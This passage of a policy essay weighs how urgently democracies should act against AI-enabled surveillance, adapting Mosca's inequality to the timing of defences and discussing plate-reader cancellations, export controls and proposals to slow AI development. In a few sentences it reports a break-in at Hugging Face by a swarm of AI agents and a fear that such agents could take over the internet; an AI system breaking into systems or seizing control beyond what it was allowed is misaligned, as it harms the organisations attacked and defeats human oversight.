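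Large networks may prove harder to give up. The Atlanta area has about 5,000 plate readers, and the city's mayor ordered a 30-day review after reports of police misuse. Los Angeles was still negotiating with Flock in September, although an inspector general had found that in two months police investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles the system had wrongly flagged as stolen. The police there objected to the contract's terms and might sign a better one.

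Even so, the cancellations are strong evidence that a police force can give up a surveillance system once it has one. Flock grew very quickly, and its customers said the cameras solved crimes, yet hundreds of local governments gave them up. Most had used them for only a few years. A force that had reduced its staff over a decade of using them might find this much harder, and the American cases don't yet include such a force.

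### What democracies can and cannot tell us about autocracies

Each of the American cancellations depended on public scrutiny and pressure of a kind that autocracies restrict. Journalists and auditors exposed misuse, residents complained in public, and councillors who ignored them risked losing the next election. In Plymouth, Minnesota, worries about data privacy were enough to produce an overwhelming vote to stop using the cameras (Kelley, 2026, *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras*). A resident of Moscow or Tehran who organised a similar campaign might be arrested, and police might use the cameras to find them.

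The technical lessons apply more widely, because all cameras need power, repairs and software, and police anywhere can go back to older methods. If a dictatorship fell, its successor could probably switch off a face recognition network in a day, but would face the same problem with stored data as the Germans did in 1990. The American cases are therefore useful evidence about what can happen after an autocracy ends, though they are almost no help in estimating whether surveillance will prevent it from ending.

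The Chinese study and the fallen dictatorships are more relevant here. They suggest that surveillance makes opposition harder and probably prolongs some regimes, but so far it has not made any of them safe from a divided leadership, the loss of an ally or an army that refuses to fight. AI could reduce the last danger by replacing soldiers and police officers, which no government has yet done on a large scale.

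Many countries lie between these extremes. About half of the countries that the research institute V-Dem tracks are autocracies, according to 80,000 Hours, but only a fifth of all countries deny their citizens any vote for their leaders or legislature. Where citizens can vote, opponents may still be able to win an election or a court case. A democracy can also become an autocracy and keep the cameras it already has. Its citizens can remove the cameras most easily while they still have councils, courts and newspapers that the government does not control.

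## How much urgency the timing justifies

A defence can prevent lasting harm only if enough people or institutions use it before the harm becomes hard to reverse. Cryptographers have a similar deadline, because large quantum computers will break many of today's ciphers. Michele Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that organisations need to replace those ciphers before anyone builds such a computer, and even sooner if their data must stay secret for a long time.

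Suppose an organisation's messages must stay secret for x years, new ciphers take y years to install, and a quantum computer that can break the current ciphers is z years away. Under the usual form of Mosca's inequality, the organisation has a problem if x + y > z. With x = 10, y = 5 and z = 12, a message sent just before the new ciphers are ready must stay secret until year 15, but someone could read it from year 12.

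The trade publication DatacenterDynamics describes a variant in which the first two terms are the time needed to find new ciphers and the time needed to spread them. This version is easy to adapt to surveillance. Let a be the years it takes to build a protective measure, b the years it takes to spread, and c the years until surveillance is hard to reverse. The measure is late if

a + b > c

### A worked example

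Suppose, for illustration, that a privacy tool takes two years to build and five to spread (b = 5), so it is in wide use after seven years. Nobody knows c, the number of years until the tool is needed, but if it is equally likely to be 4, 6 or 12, the tool has a two-in-three chance of being late. If phone makers ship the tool switched on by default and b falls to 1, it is in wide use after three years, which is soon enough in all three cases.

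| Change to the plan | In wide use after | Possible values of c | Late in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 4, 6 or 12 | Two cases of three |
| Research takes one year instead of two | 6 years | 4, 6 or 12 | One of three |
| The tool is on by default | 3 years | 4, 6 or 12 | None |
| Surveillance takes two years longer to become hard to reverse | 7 years | 6, 8 or 14 | One of three |
| The tool is on by default, but work starts two years late | 5 years | 4, 6 or 12 | One of three |

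Saving a year on research helps as much as saving a year on adoption or adding a year to c, so it makes sense to pursue whichever is easiest. That is probably saving a year on adoption, which takes five of the seven years.

Rapid progress in AI could shorten both a and c, because the same models can help engineers build a tool and help governments analyse messages. It would do less to shorten b, which depends on people's habits, budgets and laws. If a and c halved while b stayed at five years, the tool would take six years and c would be two, three or six years. The tool would be late in the first two cases and only just in time in the third.

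### Where starting now makes a difference

With only three possible dates, a short delay can seem to make no difference. Suppose instead that surveillance could become hard to reverse at any time between 4 and 12 years from now, with every moment equally likely. A tool that takes seven years to build would then have a 3/8 (37.5%) chance of being late. Each year of delay adds 12.5 percentage points to that chance, and each year saved removes the same amount, until the build time is down to four years and the chance is zero.

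The window for a measure is the period in which it can still prevent lasting harm. In general, finishing a year later raises the chance of missing the window by the probability that it closes during that year. A close danger therefore doesn't make a slow project urgent if the project would miss the window anyway.

It is already too late for most adults to keep their faces out of databases, so a better cloaking tool would do little for them, even if it came soon. But a child born today has no photos online, so the parents can still keep the child's face out of databases, and they don't need any new technology to do it.

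Plate readers in American cities are at the other extreme. Hundreds of local governments have given them up, so c seems to be many years away in most of these places. There is still a good reason to act soon, because officers have misused the cameras to track former partners. Mosca's inequality leaves out this kind of harm. In Britain, if a law on facial recognition takes two years and police keep scanning at the 2025 rate, they will scan about 17 million faces before it passes. Those scans matter even if Parliament could ban the cameras at any time.

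Starting now makes the most difference in a country where elections still work but the government is taking control of the courts and newspapers, because opponents there may have only a few years to pass a law or win a case. A ban on the domestic use of armed drones is also a good candidate for early action, because it could take full effect on the day it passes.

Many measures can also help even if they arrive late or spread slowly. Encryption protects new messages however late someone starts using it, and a tool can help long before it has spread widely if the people most at risk adopt it first. The inequality fits best where protection has to cover nearly everyone before a certain point, as it might if a government were about to become impossible to vote out.

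The value of c also varies by country. Russian police already trace protesters from video, while Scottish police have not used live facial recognition. Anyone who says that there are five years left should specify the country and what would become irreversible after that.

### What each kind of action changes

Research makes defences available sooner. A camera that provably deletes faces, for example, still needs years of engineering, and funding that work now would bring it forward. But research is the slowest way to help in places where surveillance is already widespread, because somebody still has to persuade the police to buy the resulting technology.

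Defaults and purchasing rules shorten b. Suppose a country's police rent their cameras on five-year contracts, a fifth of which expire each year. A rule that every new contract must include automatic deletion would take five years to reach every camera. If the rule also applied to existing contracts after a year's notice, b would be one year.

Governments can do some of this work before the technology is ready. Amodei suggests something similar for medicine, where a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would accept from AI simulations, so that they can use the simulations as soon as they work. Police purchasing departments could publish the standard a privacy-protecting camera would have to meet, so that manufacturers would know there was a buyer.

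A moratorium on deployment lengthens c directly, because a police force can't come to depend on cameras it doesn't have. But the force immediately loses the arrests it would have made with them. Rules that make a system easier to remove, such as requiring police to rent cameras instead of buying them, can lengthen c with fewer lost arrests.

Slower AI development should lengthen c too, but only for surveillance that needs better AI than exists today. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. With two extra years in the worked example, the tool would be late in one case instead of two.

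But Amodei wants that time mainly for research on keeping AI under control. He was responding to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and to the July break-in at Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

Extra time is also useless unless people do something with it. Amodei thinks a pause in AI development in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The objection is weaker for surveillance, because legislators already knew by 2023 how police used facial recognition and could have used a pause to pass laws about it.

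### Whether to wait until the effects are clearer

The best-known argument about timing in technology policy is the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei cites. David Collingridge argued in *The social control of technology* (1980) that by the time a technology's harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause.

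*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology becomes harder to control because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to it, and some of them acquire an interest in keeping it. With police cameras, those with such an interest include the supplier, the officers trained to use them, and the politician who announced the funding.

The Collingridge dilemma therefore gives a reason to wait and a reason to act now, and which is stronger depends on how much people already know. They know a great deal about facial recognition, including how Russia uses it to trace protesters and how it has led American police to arrest the wrong people. Waiting another five years would probably increase the number of people who want to keep the cameras more than it would increase that knowledge. The reason to wait is stronger for AI that reads a whole population's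 messages, because few cases are public and legislators might easily ban the wrong thing.

Collingridge favoured making decisions easy to correct over trying to predict their effects better. In surveillance, that means short contracts, early deletion of data and laws that expire unless renewed, none of which requires anyone to predict correctly which harm will be the worst.

### Whether early rules would fit later systems

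An early law can also regulate the wrong feature of a technology. Buterin gives the example of SB-1047, a 2024 Californian bill that applied to AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a very capable model for about $6 million. Newer models were also beginning to use more of their computing power to answer questions and less in training, so training cost was becoming a worse measure of what a model could do. A commentary on the legal affairs site Lawfare says many other American bills have the same problem, because their definitions of AI may not cover future models.

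This is a good argument against laws that define a danger by its technical details, but a much weaker one against laws that define it by what someone does to people. A rule that police need a judge's approval before identifying people at a demonstration would apply to live cameras, searches of old video, drones and future technologies. Legislators could have written that rule in 2016, and it would not need updating now.

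Some rules need technical details, such as a maximum error rate for face recognition. Those details belong in a code that officials can revise, as long as the act contains the basic limits.

Amodei's own proposals show another way a law could fail to cover surveillance. In June he suggested that the government should be able to block an AI model that fails safety tests, but only for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that makes the other three worse. The narrow list is meant to prevent officials from abusing the power for political reasons. But a model could pass every test and still be extremely good at finding dissidents. Surveillance would need its own law, which makes sense because the harm depends much more on who uses the model than on the model itself.

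### Whether urgency would concentrate power

People in a hurry often give someone new powers, and those powers can outlast the emergency. Buterin's warning about self-appointed protectors applies here too, because an emergency agency that monitors every large computer to prevent AI surveillance could itself become a danger.

This objection is largely right, and no timetable can resolve it. If a hurried measure gives the government a tool for watching people, it may shorten c instead of lengthening it. But many urgent measures create no such tool. A ban on agencies buying citizens' data and a requirement to delete video both reduce the government's power, and encryption by default gives officials no new tool to misuse. There is little reason to delay these measures for fear of concentrating power.

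Other measures are harder to judge. The testing regime Amodei wants would let officials block an AI company's product, and a hostile government might use that power against a company that had refused to help with surveillance. He proposes safeguards against political favouritism, and independent courts could enforce them. The same law would be much more dangerous in a country whose government already controls the courts.

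### Whether the danger might pass

A more optimistic reason for patience is that AI may give hackers only a temporary advantage, as Maschmeyer forecasts in an essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents took 17,600 actions in four days, or about one every 20 seconds. All that activity helped the company detect them quickly.

Amodei fears that AI will let governments break into everyone's phone, but the more phones a government breaks into, the more likely someone is to notice. If each break-in had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the method, a government that attacked 100 phones would have about a 99% chance of going undetected. With 100,000 phones, the chance would be less than 1 in 20,000. Once someone exposes the method, the manufacturer can fix the flaw for everybody. AI might make break-ins quieter, and a government might not care who noticed,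 but mass hacking is probably harder to keep up than a few successful attacks would suggest.

However, Maschmeyer does not recommend waiting. He says the good outcome "will not come by itself", and wants governments to help small organisations adopt AI defences and to build decoy systems that waste an attacking AI's time. A temporary advantage for surveillance can also do permanent damage, because better security later won't protect messages that a government has already copied.

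### The case for a democratic lead

People who agree that little time is left can still draw opposite conclusions about AI development. In January, Amodei argued that democracies should stay ahead. He wanted them to stop selling chips, chip-making equipment and data centres to China, and called this perhaps the single most important action available.

His argument depends on timing. China is several years behind the United States in making advanced chips in large numbers, and he expects powerful AI to arrive within those years. If he is right, export controls could keep the Chinese government from getting it first. If powerful AI takes 15 years, China may be making all the chips it needs by then, and the controls would have achieved much less. Slower progress would also leave more time for Buterin's plan of building defences.

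Besides getting more chips, a company can catch up through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. In July, Anthropic said its Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Anthropic concluded that the United States should tighten its export controls. But a chip ban does not stop anyone from copying answers, although a company with fewer chips can do less with the answers it copies.

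Export controls are also unlikely to stop the Chinese government from doing the kind of surveillance that is possible now, such as searching its citizens' conversations. Suppose that each of China's 1.4 billion people speaks 16,000 words a day, that microphones capture and transcribe all of it, and that one chip running a small model can process 10,000 words a second. Each chip could process 864 million words a day, so about 26,000 chips could process everything once. That is a large data centre, but China already has far more chips. The controls could still limit how many powerful AI systems the government runs, which is what Amodei mainly wants.

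### Arming democratic governments

A democratic lead also gives democratic governments powerful tools that they may turn on their own citizens. Amodei accepts this, and compares AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can attack the body. He fears that because AI tools need so few people to operate them, a handful of officials could get around the safeguards that normally keep armies and intelligence agencies from acting at home. He says democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents.

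The rule is sensible, but American defence agencies were already using Anthropic's models when he stated it, and the civil-liberties laws that he thinks should limit them did not exist. In the terms of the inequality, c began at home when the tools arrived, but a has barely begun for the laws. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for AI legislation, none of which is about surveillance. They cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development.

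In *The Race to What*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which AI capabilities a lead would cover, how long it would last, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. A government that expects to fall permanently behind in three years has a strong reason to speed up, and perhaps to take risks it would otherwise avoid. An attempt to gain time could therefore reduce the time available.

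Bauschard also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make energy, factories and alliances unimportant. This is a serious objection to racing to build such a system, but it matters less for surveillance, because a government can read its citizens' messages with AI that is far too weak to escape human control.

China's official reaction was hostile. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes an expert who called Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead "groundless". State media would probably have made this criticism whatever his motives were. Anthropic does stand to gain from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but that doesn't show the restrictions are wrong.

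### The case for slowing everyone

Buterin dislikes export controls because they assume "we trust our side, but not the other side". He criticises a plan by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the United States would race to a decisive advantage and then in effect force China to accept limits on its computers. He thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. If anyone has to accept limits, he would rather they apply to everyone equally, as his computing pause would.

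For surveillance, an equal slowdown could lengthen c in every country at once without giving any government a new advantage over its own people. But it would be hard to get governments to agree and then to check that they comply. In January Amodei thought this was hopeless, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down. Buterin himself admits that slowing down is unstable, since whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. He cites nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far, but doesn't expect such strategies to work forever.

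*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, suggests a limit that would be easier to check. The United States and China would agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each could build. Inspectors can't easily see what software a computer runs, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. The post argues that even a crude limit would cause a significant delay, because AI that improves itself needs enormous amounts of new computing power. But the 26,000 chips in the earlier example would need only about 0.04 gigawatts, so the agreement wouldn't limit that kind of surveillance.

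By September Amodei had moved some way towards this side. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, describes Amodei's essay as a change of direction, but with modest first steps. Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Limiting the pace of development would require agreement among companies in democratic countries and then, if possible, with authoritarian governments. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported a voluntary slowdown and that more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government.

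Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China. The two policies can be compatible, because a country a year ahead can slow down by up to a year before it loses its lead, and controls that preserve the lead leave more room to slow down. But Chinese negotiators may see little reason to slow down at the request of a country that is trying to keep them behind. The United States has managed both before, when it signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting exports to it. So far, negotiations with China have produced little. In November Amodei welcomed an incident hotline between the two countries, which is useful in a crisis but does not limit either country's AI.

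Legislators can pass most laws against domestic surveillance before this dispute is settled. If Congress stopped American agencies from buying citizens' location records, no AI company would have to train its models more slowly, and China would gain no chips. The same is true of a British law on police cameras. An intelligence agency might lose some useful information, which legislators should weigh, but they don't need an agreement with China before they vote.
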